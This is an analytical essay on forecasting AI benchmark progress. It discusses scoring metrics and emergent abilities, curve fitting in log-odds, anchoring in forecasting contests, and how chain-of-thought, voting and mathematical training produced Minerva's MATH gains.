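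*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps result from how answers are scored. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts as correct only when all *L* of its tokens are right, then accuracy is roughly *p*^*L*. For a five-digit answer, raising *p* from 60% to 90% raises accuracy from 8% to 59%, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. The paper acknowledges that this is false but finds that the formula matches the observed pattern.

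"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped at the largest sizes, but scoring the same answers by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance, which the original tests had been too small to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One required the output to match the target exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model put its highest probability on the right option.

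MATH gives no partial credit either, so the same argument applies. Suppose every problem takes ten steps and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 77% to 93%, the score rises from about 7% to 48%, which is close to what happened between 2021 and 2022. In log-odds, step accuracy improves by 1.4 and the final score by 2.5. Log-odds therefore do not fully straighten the trend on this kind of test, and low scores can rise faster than a straight line in log-odds predicts. A forecaster could have allowed for this by using grades for the steps as well as the final answers, if anyone had published them. Even if accuracy rose smoothly with model size, it might not rise smoothly over time, because a new technique can improve every step at once.

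Other researchers dispute how much scoring methods explain sudden jumps in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' accuracy on MMLU during training, along with the probability they gave to the correct answer and their Brier score. All three measures improved abruptly once training loss fell below a certain level, even though the last two give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

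Multiple-choice accuracy is also hard to predict because a model's choice depends on how much probability it puts on each wrong option, and that amount fluctuates as models grow. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions tracked training compute, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% for the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the link again. The guessing correction doesn't account for these fluctuations, because it assumes that a model that doesn't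 know the answer picks evenly among all four options.

### How well fitted curves have predicted

S-curves usually fit benchmark scores about as well as straight lines do, so they are not clearly the right shape. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gave each model a single number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumed that scores follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the gap between capability and difficulty. It then replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Both versions had a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This exercise filled in some scores from others, so it does not test forecasts of future scores.

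Ho and colleagues summarise an earlier study, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), as finding that benchmark scores are moderately predictable from training compute. Owen also found that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues met the same problem with new benchmarks. When nearly all the available scores lie on the flat part, as they did for MATH in 2021, the fit tends to make the test look harder than it is.

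Their capability scale rises in roughly a straight line over time, but its slope changed too. Extending the trend from September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because models that reason at length before answering had just arrived. Their best estimate is that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted two kinds of S-curve and a straight line to the best scores over time on five benchmarks, penalising the S-curves for their extra parameters. On MMLU, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 94% fitted best by a narrow margin. On MATH, a straight line in raw accuracy fitted best by a clear margin, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 104%, an impossible score. Krakauer had only 7 to 10 points for each benchmark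 and calls his statistical conclusions provisional, so his MATH result is more a reason not to assume an S-curve than evidence for a straight line.

S-curves do work when researchers have many measurements from one controlled process. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models a system's pass rate as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. During each training run, the researchers tested the system every 100 steps on 1,000 unseen problems, with 16 attempts at each. The fits became more stable when they left out the earliest, low-compute results, but forecasters in 2021 had almost nothing except early results.

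Extrapolating a fitted curve can fail even within training runs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fits an S-curve to accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and extends it to later stages of training. The extended curve overestimates accuracy, with a typical error of 11 percentage points.

The slope can also change between generations of models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the log-odds of the highest score that models of a given size could reach at a given time. On MATH's hardest problems, the estimated effect of size tripled between the earlier and later periods, and the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94%. A forecaster who had fitted the earlier models perfectly in log-odds would still have missed almost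 all of that rise.

Extending a trend seems to work well over short horizons. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares several ways of predicting benchmark results. Using the latest score as the forecast gave an error about a third smaller than using the historical average in yearly data, and a fifth smaller in monthly data. In the monthly data, all five methods that modelled the trend, including a straight line and one that lets the trend fade, did better still. But the slope has little time to change in a month, and the forecasts of 2021 had to reach at least ten months ahead.

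### Using the scale, and when it misleads

Forecasters should correct scores for guessing, convert them to log-odds, and extend the trend on that scale, but spend most of their effort on estimating the slope. If a test has only one early score, they have to estimate the slope from other tests in their first year or two. If the trend contains one big jump, they should ask whether its cause can repeat, and compare a forecast using the trend's full slope with one using about half that slope. A straight line through raw accuracy is good enough when the score is between 30% and 70% and the forecast covers only a few months.

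Short histories mislead most when someone fits a curve to them to find when progress begins to slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR concluded that this horizon grows exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same 15 leading models and placed the turning point in June 2025, which had already passed.

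A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-5, which came out two months after the turning point of Ge and colleagues' curve, at 214 minutes, so a curve passing near that value would level off at about seven hours or less. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it warns that its tasks measure such long horizons poorly. Ge and colleagues offered their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a forecast, and the later results show that it was fragile too.

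Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that the highest possible score is 100%. If the answer key has errors, even a perfect model will score lower than that, and a forecaster who uses ordinary log-odds will expect gains that cannot show up in the scores. To correct for this, forecasters can estimate the ceiling *c* and, with a guessing floor *g*, convert (*p* − *g*)/(*c* − *g*) to log-odds instead of *p*.

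The choice of scale matters for SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a starting score of 72%, a median forecast of 88% and a result of 81%. Some forecasters had argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, and expected a limit of around 90%. But an S-curve with that limit is steepest at 45%, so a score of 72% is well past the steepest point. In log-odds scaled to the 90% limit, the actual gain was 0.8 and the forecast gain was 2.4.

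The limit may have been lower than 90%. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the test, and found faulty marking in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. A model that had seen the problems in training could score higher, and the audit found that some models had.

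An index that combines several tests can keep rising after models reach the maximum score on one of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* builds its mathematics index from models' answers to individual questions in MATH's hardest level and in more difficult tests such as FrontierMath. It fits one ability score per model, accounting for how hard each question is and how well the question separates strong models from weak ones.

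## Setting the starting point: did the current best score hold forecasts down?

A trend forecast depends on its starting point as well as its slope, so an error in the starting point carries into the forecast. Moving the date of one MMLU score three months later changed the extrapolated score for June 2023 by 5 or 6 points. Many forecasters instead take the best score so far and add what seems a reasonable amount, which may keep their forecasts too close to that score.

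### Anchoring and reasoned caution

Psychologists call this effect anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed volunteers a spinning wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked the volunteers whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

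Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting growth. Students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the list began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers, then adjusted upwards by far too little. Tversky and Kahneman thought the same habit made people's ranges too narrow, because someone asked for a 90th percentile starts from a best guess and moves too little. Anchoring could therefore produce both the low medians and the narrow ranges in the benchmark forecasts.

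Unlike a number on a wheel, a benchmark record carries information about next year's record, which can't be lower. For many quantities, next year's value is also close to this year's. In the XPT, even the pooled median forecast beat the no-change rule only by a margin that the Forecasting Research Institute calls weak evidence. A forecaster may therefore have good reasons to stay near the current value. Anchoring is the better explanation if forecasts move toward whatever number the organisers display, or if they don't change when someone points out that a higher score is already achievable.

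### Traces of anchoring in the contests

One forecaster who had entered both Hypermind's contest and the XPT recalled that Hypermind showed participants a plot of the current scores. They thought the plot was useful in general, but guessed that it had anchored the less informed participants downwards. Everyone on Hypermind saw the same scores, so this guess can't be tested by comparing two groups, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel.

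The 2021 forecasts only partly fit the idea that the current best score held forecasts down. The crowd's median forecasts for June 2022 were 5.8 points above the record at the time on MATH and 8.2 points above it on MMLU, while the records rose by 43.4 and 18.6 points. But the same people expected 52% on MATH by 2025, more than seven times the score they were shown, so they were willing to move far from that score over four years.

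The forecasts on two questions in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament look more like anchoring. On one benchmark, the middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 58.94 to 59.01, and the result was 60.5. The analyst who annotated the data blamed anchoring. No one had set a new record for months, and the result that came out after the question closed was unsurprising given several years of scores. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the median forecast was 58.9 and the result was 63.3. The analyst saw no sudden jump in the trend that would explain the miss.

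The superforecasters' first-round XPT forecast for MATH, which had a 95th percentile of 55%, is weaker evidence of anchoring than it seems. If they knew about the 50.3% score, they gave only a 5% chance to a gain of more than about five points in two years, which would be very strong evidence of anchoring. But Steinhardt's reading is that they had not foreseen that result. In that case, they started from 6.9% and left room for a gain of 48 points, so their error was using an out-of-date starting point.

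In a written rationale from the later round, at least one participant compared the 50.3% score with the 12.7% that Hypermind had predicted, and called this "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters' final forecasts for MATH were still too low.

Other rationales give reasons for caution that have nothing to do with a displayed number. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI-risk questions with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes one team as writing that predictions by AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Another team recalled that AI development had missed its forecast dates before. Teams arguing for higher forecasts answered that progress in particular domains was often ahead of expert predictions, and one listed Minerva, the Google model behind the 50.3%, among systems that few researchers would have expected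 ten years earlier. These teams were discussing catastrophes and general AI, so they may not have reasoned the same way about MATH. Still, a forecaster who discounts AI enthusiasm because of its past failures would have the same reason to do so if the displayed score were different.

A 2025 survey by the AI Digest comes closer to an experiment, because its 421 participants worked from different starting points when they forecast AI progress over the year. According to Epoch AI, the survey first gave 55% as the current score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, and corrected it several weeks later to the 72% that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model. Some participants still reasoned from 55% in their written rationales. Starting from 55% should have lowered the forecasts, but the median forecast was 7 points too high.

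The survey also understated the starting point for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It gave $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, and Epoch AI calculated that this would have given them at most $19.2 billion if they had started from the newer figure. Correcting the starting point would therefore have removed less than a quarter of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

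On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the test's release. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. Forecasts rose with the best score, but o3 was also new evidence of how fast scores could rise, so the shift could reflect either anchoring or ordinary learning.

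### What published methods could already score

The clearest case is MMLU in the summer of 2022, because forecasters could have calculated a better starting point from published results. The record was Chinchilla's 67.5%. On the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics, Chinchilla averaged only 54.9%. Minerva, which Google had trained further on mathematical and scientific text, averaged 75%. On July 17, 2022, Steinhardt calculated what would happen if a single model matched whichever of the two was better in each group:

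(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points.

Adding this to 67.5% gives a combined baseline of 74.2%, the score that already published methods would reach if someone put them together. No leaderboard showed this score because nobody had reported it.

Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was still 72.5% when its questions closed four weeks later. This implies that the crowd saw less than an even chance of any laboratory reaching 74.2% within a year, whether by combining the two advances or by finding something else as good.

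One argument for that view was that DeepMind owned Chinchilla and Google owned PaLM, on which Minerva was built, and one of them would have had to train a new model. Steinhardt put the chance of this at about 65%. Anyone who accepted his estimate had to put the median above 74.2%, even if they expected no other progress.

To show how much the choice matters, the table adds twelve months of gains to each starting point, at Steinhardt's estimated rate of 1.2 points a month and at the slower rate he expected, 0.9. The actual score was 86.4%.

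| Starting point | No further gains (%) | 0.9 points a month (%) | 1.2 points a month (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reported score, 67.5% | 67.5 | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| Combined baseline, 74.2% | 74.2 | 85.0 | 88.6 |

At the slower rate, moving to the combined baseline cuts the error from 8.1 points to 1.4. At the faster rate, it changes the forecast from 4.5 points too low to 2.2 points too high. Hypermind's crowd expected only about 5 points of progress in the year. Adding those 5 points to 74.2% would have given a forecast of 79.2%, which is 7.2 points too low instead of 13.9. The starting point therefore accounts for about half of the crowd's error on MMLU, and the expected rate of progress accounts for the other half.

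However, this arithmetic makes the combined baseline look better than it is. The rate of 1.2 points a month describes how fast *reported* records had risen. At any date there are published methods that nobody has yet combined, so in June 2023 the combined baseline would again be above the record. If the gap were always 6.7 points, adding the trend to the plain record would give the right forecast. Adding the trend to the combined baseline predicts next year's combined baseline, and the record should be somewhat lower.

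GPT-4 set the 2023 record this way, with five example questions in the prompt and without writing out its working or looking anything up in documents. Steinhardt later noted that several public techniques would probably have raised the score, but nobody had formally documented them on MMLU. So a forecaster should raise the starting point only to the extent that the gap between the record and what public techniques could achieve is unusually wide. It probably was in July 2022, because Minerva had come out less than three weeks earlier and other laboratories had not had time to copy it.

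Steinhardt's calculation was also more reliable about the score than about how models would reach it. He credited GPT-4's gain mainly to its size, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much mathematical text it used. The Chinchilla and Minerva results had shown that 74.2% was achievable, and a larger model scored well above that.

### Why first scores are low

When a test is new, as MATH was in 2021, the best score is a less reliable measure of what existing methods can do, because few people have tried to raise it. The best score is the highest of all attempts, so it tends to rise with the number of attempts even if nobody invents a new method.

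If each attempt's score, in log-odds, were a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 5 attempts would on average lie 1.16 above the middle of the curve, and the best of 50 would lie 2.25 above it. That difference alone would lift a record of 6.9% to about 18%. Real attempts are not independent draws, and the standard deviation of 1 is only an assumption, but on these numbers the extra attempts would raise the record by more than the crowd forecast for MATH's first year.

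The cause of a low first score can also be unclear. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 review pointed out that GPT-2 scored under 15% on nearly every subject and difficulty level of MATH. It might not have understood the questions, or it might have understood many of them but been too poor at arithmetic to finish any. Better arithmetic would raise the score quickly in the second case but hardly at all in the first, and the 6.9% score didn't show which was true.

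LAMBADA's first score of 7.3% is an example of an anchor that failed for this reason. *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) raised the score to 49% by treating the task as reading comprehension and applying a kind of neural network that other researchers had already built for that purpose. It reached 49% even though its models could only choose a word that appeared in the passage. Because the method was already in print when the test came out, the combined baseline was much higher than 7.3% from the start. Progress was slower after that, with OpenAI's GPT-2 reaching 63% in early 2019.

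Steinhardt's guess that MATH would slow down after its first jump came partly from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which plots progress on several popular benchmarks on one scale, with the first score at −1 and human performance at 0. His research group also looked at a test on which the best score went from 67% to 86% within two months and then took another four to pass 90%. Progress on that test also slowed in log-odds, with a gain of 1.1 in the first two months and 0.4 in the next four, so the slowdown is not just an effect of the percentage scale.

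Scores on a new test don't always jump early. On MMLU, the 48.9% published with the test was still the record in the summer of 2021, so a forecaster who had expected immediate gains would have been wrong for most of a year. *Dynabench* may also overstate how common early jumps are, because it covers popular benchmarks, and tests on which nobody makes progress are less likely to become popular. The early jumps are a reason to allow for a much higher score on a new test, but not enough reason to make that score the median forecast.

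### The forecasts that were too high

Forecasters overestimated the hardware and paper counts that Prieto checked, the scores on the altered images, and the progress of climate technology. If anchoring held forecasts down whenever a quantity was rising, these forecasts would have been too low.

One answer is that forecasters who always add a moderate amount to the current value will guess too low when a quantity rises quickly and too high when it barely moves. That would fit the altered images but not machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, where the superforecasters' median was 32 times the amount captured in 2024. Capture in 2022 is very unlikely to have been much higher than in 2024, so these forecasters had moved very far from the current value.

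Anchoring can explain any miss if the anchor can be chosen after the result is known. People might anchor on whatever number is most prominent, which for a climate technology could be a government target or a company's plans, but nobody has recorded what numbers the forecasters had in mind. The Hypermind contest allows a fairer test because the same people used the same interface for all four benchmarks. If the interface displayed the current score for each, the display can't explain why forecasts were far too low on MATH and slightly too high on the altered images.

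A simpler explanation is that forecasters who know little about a field assume moderate progress everywhere. That is sensible when they can't tell what will move fast, and it would produce errors in both directions even if they weren't shown the current best score. It explains the spread of Prieto's results better than anchoring does, but it fits the 2022 MMLU forecasts less well, because public information already distinguished MMLU from slow-moving benchmarks and the crowd still forecast too low.

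The crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH was too low mainly because the crowd expected too little improvement, not because of its starting point. With the gain in log-odds that it expected, the crowd would have needed to start from 34%, five times the record, to reach 50.3%. The obvious untried combination was to train the largest GPT-3 on the mathematics exercises that had helped GPT-2, and nothing published at the time suggested that this would score near 34%.

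### Starting from the combined baseline

A forecaster should first check the current record, when it was set, and whether the method would count under the question's rules. It also matters who ran the test. OpenAI measured o3's 25% on FrontierMath itself, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's own tests, where o3's highest score was about 18.7%. A forecaster who started from 25% began more than 6 points too high.

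The forecaster should next split the test into parts for which different models have published scores, take the best score on each part, and weight these scores by each part's share of the test to get a combined baseline. The forecaster should then estimate how likely it is that someone will combine the methods before the deadline. If the chance is above one half, the median forecast should exceed the combined baseline by the usual trend minus the gap that will probably remain at the deadline. If the test is less than about a year old, the upper end of the range should also allow for a jump like LAMBADA's.

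This works best on tests such as MMLU that report separate scores for many subjects. If a benchmark reports only one overall percentage, there is nothing to swap. Choosing the better of two scores also favours lucky ones, and this bias is larger for subjects with fewer questions. On a subject with 100 questions, a model that answers half of them correctly has a random error of about 5 points, so picking the higher score of two equally good models can inflate the result by nearly 3 points. Steinhardt avoided most of this bias by swapping 19 subjects as one block.

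The gains from different methods also don't always add up. A laboratory training a stronger general model may leave out the specialised data that made an older one good at mathematics, which Steinhardt listed among the things he had forgotten to consider in his own forecasts. On a test that many groups have worked on for years, someone will usually have tried the obvious combinations already, so the combined baseline will be close to the record.

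## Allowing for new techniques: chain-of-thought, voting and training on mathematics

A combined baseline includes only published methods, and most of the methods that would raise the MATH record from 6.9% to 50.3% had not been published by August 2021. Google researchers published the three main ones in the first half of 2022. In January they showed how to make a model write out its working, and in March how to pick the most common of many answers. In June they reported the results of training a large model further on mathematical text.

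### Writing out the steps

A language model produces one token at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each. One algebra problem in MATH asks for the y-intercept of the line that is parallel to *y* = 4*x* + 6 and passes through (5, 10). A model that has to answer without writing out any steps must find the slope, multiply it by 5 and subtract the result from 10 before it writes the minus sign in "−10".

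A model that writes out its working can start by stating that parallel lines have the same slope, so the line is *y* = 4*x* + *b*. It can then write that 10 = 4 × 5 + *b*, and then that *b* = −10. Each step follows easily from the one before, because the model reads its own earlier text.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their working without extra training. They put a few solved problems, usually eight, before each question, with the working shown for each problem. In their illustration, the question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the solved problem in the prompt gives only the answer, the model replies 27. When it includes the working, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

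On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The 62-billion-parameter version rose from 9.6% to 29.9%, but the 8-billion version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Small models wrote fluent reasoning steps that were illogical.

Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the working helped. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote its working first. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead, which gave it extra computation but no intermediate results, and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer. The gain therefore seems to come from writing the intermediate results before the answer.

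### Taking a vote

A model can write many different solutions to one problem if it chooses each token partly at random. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer. This majority voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting works because correct solutions reach the same answer more often than wrong ones do. On the line problem, the solution supplied with MATH substitutes the point into *y* = 4*x* + *b*, while Google's model used the formula for a line with a known slope through a known point, and both get −10. Two solutions with errors in different places will usually end at different numbers.

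Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time, and its most common wrong answer turns up 10% of the time. Over 64 attempts, the right answer will get about 19 votes and the wrong one about 6, and the right answer will beat the wrong one more than 99% of the time. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, voting will pick that answer nearly every time. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays.

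### Minerva

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, combined chain-of-thought and voting with a third method, further training on mathematics. They continued training PaLM on text from a 38.5-billion-token dataset of mathematical web pages and scientific preprints, and called the result Minerva. Ordinary cleaning strips formulas out of web pages, so they wrote software that kept the formulas intact. The largest Minerva model trained on 26 billion tokens from this dataset, about a thirtieth of the 780 billion used to train PaLM.

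They then showed the model four solved problems before each question, sampled 64 solutions (256 for the smaller versions), and took the most common final answer. The table gives the MATH scores in percent.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

Minerva's training data includes web pages from as late as January 2022, ten months after MATH came out, so the model could have seen the test. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the web data for text matching the 100 correct answers that had won the largest majority votes. They read the 250 closest documents and found none of the questions. They also changed the wording or numbers in twenty problems, and the model did about as well on the new versions. About 8% of a sample of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning.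 These samples are small, but they don't suggest that leaked questions or lucky guesses produced much of the 43-point gain.

### Dividing the gain

PaLM's 540-billion-parameter version, prompted with four worked examples, beat the old record by only 1.9 points. Training on mathematics then added 24.8 points, and voting added another 16.7.

This split misleadingly suggests that written working is almost worthless. Lewkowycz and colleagues published no MATH score for a model that answered directly, so the 1.9 points combine the effects of written working and a much larger model. The other gains probably depended on written working too, because a model can't use much of what it learned from worked mathematics in a one-number answer, and voting needs varied solutions to choose among.

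The share of the gain credited to each method also depends on the order in which the methods are added. The next table breaks down the 45.9-point gap between PaLM at 62 billion parameters and the full Minerva at 540 billion. Nobody published a score for PaLM with voting on MATH, so the last row is an estimate.

| Order | Size | Training on mathematics | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, training, voting | 4.4 | 24.8 | 16.7 |
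| Training, size, voting | 6.0 | 23.2 | 16.7 |
| Training, voting, size | 6.9 | 23.2 | 15.8 |
| Size, voting, training | 4.4 | about 7.5 | about 34 |

Voting added 11.3, 15.8 and 16.7 points to Minerva's scores at the three model sizes, but in log-odds it added a nearly constant 0.73, 0.70 and 0.69. The estimate assumes that voting would also have added 0.7 to PaLM, raising its score from 8.8% to about 16%. The same gain in log-odds is worth more points when the score is closer to 50%, so a method tends to get more credit the later it is added. Order matters even more for model size. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters adds 7.3 points if counted first and 24.9 if counted last.

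Using log-odds does not remove every interaction. Training on mathematics added 2.4 to the log-odds at the smallest model size and 1.7 at the largest, perhaps because the smallest model trained on six times as much of the new text. Some gains also overlap. Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter versions of PaLM and Minerva on MATH's practice problems. Minerva had apparently already learned what it could from such problems, since its score slipped from 14.1% to 13.4%, while PaLM's rose from 1.5% to as much as 5.6%.

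### What was knowable in August 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried written working on MATH, and it made things worse. When the largest GPT-2 wrote a full solution before its answer, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake derailed everything the model wrote afterwards. They added that written solutions could help once models stopped confusing themselves in this way. (The revised version of their paper cites work from August 2021, so some of this may have come too late for the contest.)

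The earlier example of a ten-step problem shows how close GPT-2 may have been to benefiting from written working. If one wrong step ruins the answer, its 5.3% score with written working implies that it got each step right about 75% of the time. It would have needed about 77% to match the 6.9% it scored by answering directly. The toy example ignores much, but it suggests that a modest improvement in reliability could make written working more accurate than answering directly.

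Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a larger model, GPT-3, but their prompt gave only the answers to its example problems because full solutions took up too much space. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tried shorter worked examples, though later results suggest the gain would have been modest. PaLM scored 8.8% with such examples, and OpenAI's latest public model in mid-2022 scored 19.1%.

Training on mathematics was easier to spot. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on their collection of exercises, while a GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters and no such training scored 5.2%. The exercises therefore helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in size. But both scores were near 5%, so a forecaster would have found it hard to predict from them that the technique would lead to a record.

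Hendrycks and colleagues were right that MATH needed new algorithms more than bigger models. PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 but scored only 8.8% without extra training on mathematics. However, they did not predict when those algorithms would arrive, which forecasters in the contest had to estimate.

The idea behind voting was also partly available. Lewkowycz and colleagues credit Chen, Tworek and colleagues, who had published a code-writing model in July 2021, with helping to show that sampling many solutions and filtering them is useful.

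More techniques appeared soon after the contest. In October 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and trained a second model to rank the first model's solutions. This raised GPT-3's score from 35% to 55%, according to figures that Wang and colleagues quote. In December Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, in *Show Your Work*, reported that models that failed at long addition could do it if they wrote intermediate results on a "scratchpad". They said this surprised them. A forecaster in January 2022 therefore had much better evidence about MATH than one in August 2021, although the record on MATH was still 6.9%.

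### Did the forecasters make a mistake?

One defence of the forecasters is that nobody could have predicted these methods. The people who knew MATH best had tried having models write out their working, and it had failed. The method hurts small models, so experiments on GPT-2 could not have shown its value, and the largest gain came from training on a dataset that did not yet exist. On this view, 12.7% was a reasonable median forecast, and the June 2022 result was bad luck.

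Forecasters can expect a new method without knowing what it will be. A new method can raise a record but can't lower it, so a forecaster who leaves out every method she can't name will, over many questions, forecast too low. Researchers had been improving language models quickly for years, and some of their ideas were likely to raise scores on a new test that few people had worked on.

The reply seems right about the principle, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. Five relevant papers appeared in the nine months from October 2021 to June 2022. In August 2021 a forecaster would have had to estimate that rate from other tests, even though tests differ. The same crowd's forecast for the deliberately altered images was already 3.8 points too high, and a generous allowance for unnamed methods would have made it worse.

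### Why MMLU is a harder case

New techniques explain the 2022 result on MATH well, but they explain much less of forecasters' errors on MMLU. GPT-4 set its MMLU record without chain-of-thought or training aimed at the test, and the previous record holder, Chinchilla, was also a general model.

The new techniques could raise scores on parts of MMLU. On the science and mathematics subjects, PaLM scored 58.7% and Minerva 63.9%, or 75.0% when Minerva also wrote out its reasoning and voted. These subjects make up a third of the test, so the full 16.3-point gain adds only about 5.4 points to the overall MMLU score, while the record rose by 18.9 points between June 2022 and June 2023. GPT-4 may also have used new methods that OpenAI has kept secret, but outsiders can't check this, and secret methods could be used to explain any result.

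### How large an allowance should be

Published gains show roughly how much one new technique raises benchmark scores. Two of the figures below come from *TinyGSM* (2023), which describes a model with only 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on word problems that a larger model had written, then added a second model to check its answers.

| Technique and model | Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in log-odds |
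|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written working, PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 | 1.8 |
| Voting, PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 0.8 |
| Trained checker, GPT-3 175B | GSM8K | 35 | 55 | 0.8 |
| Mathematical text, PaLM 540B | MATH | 8.8 | 33.6 | 1.7 |
| Voting, Minerva 540B | MATH | 33.6 | 50.3 | 0.7 |
| Made-up exercises, 1.3B model | GSM8K | 44.6 | 68.2 | 1.0 |
| Trained checker, 1.3B model | GSM8K | 68.2 | 81.5 | 0.7 |

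The average gain is about 1.1 in log-odds. The crowd's median forecast for June 2022 was 0.67 above the record, enough for only one improvement about the size of voting. However, the table overstates the typical gain from a new idea, because researchers rarely publish the ones that fail. It also covers only mathematics.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed a wider range of techniques and estimated how much more training compute a developer would need to match the improvement from each. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

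Those compute multiples are hard to turn into a forecast for a test like MATH. In 2021, a fifteenfold increase in GPT-2's size had raised its MATH score by 1.5 points. On that trend, a fivefold increase would add less than one point, while voting added 17 points and training on mathematical text added 25. Wei and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought helps most on tests where larger models gain little, and a compute multiple converts into the fewest points on those tests. The gains from a technique on similar tests, measured in log-odds, are a safer guide.

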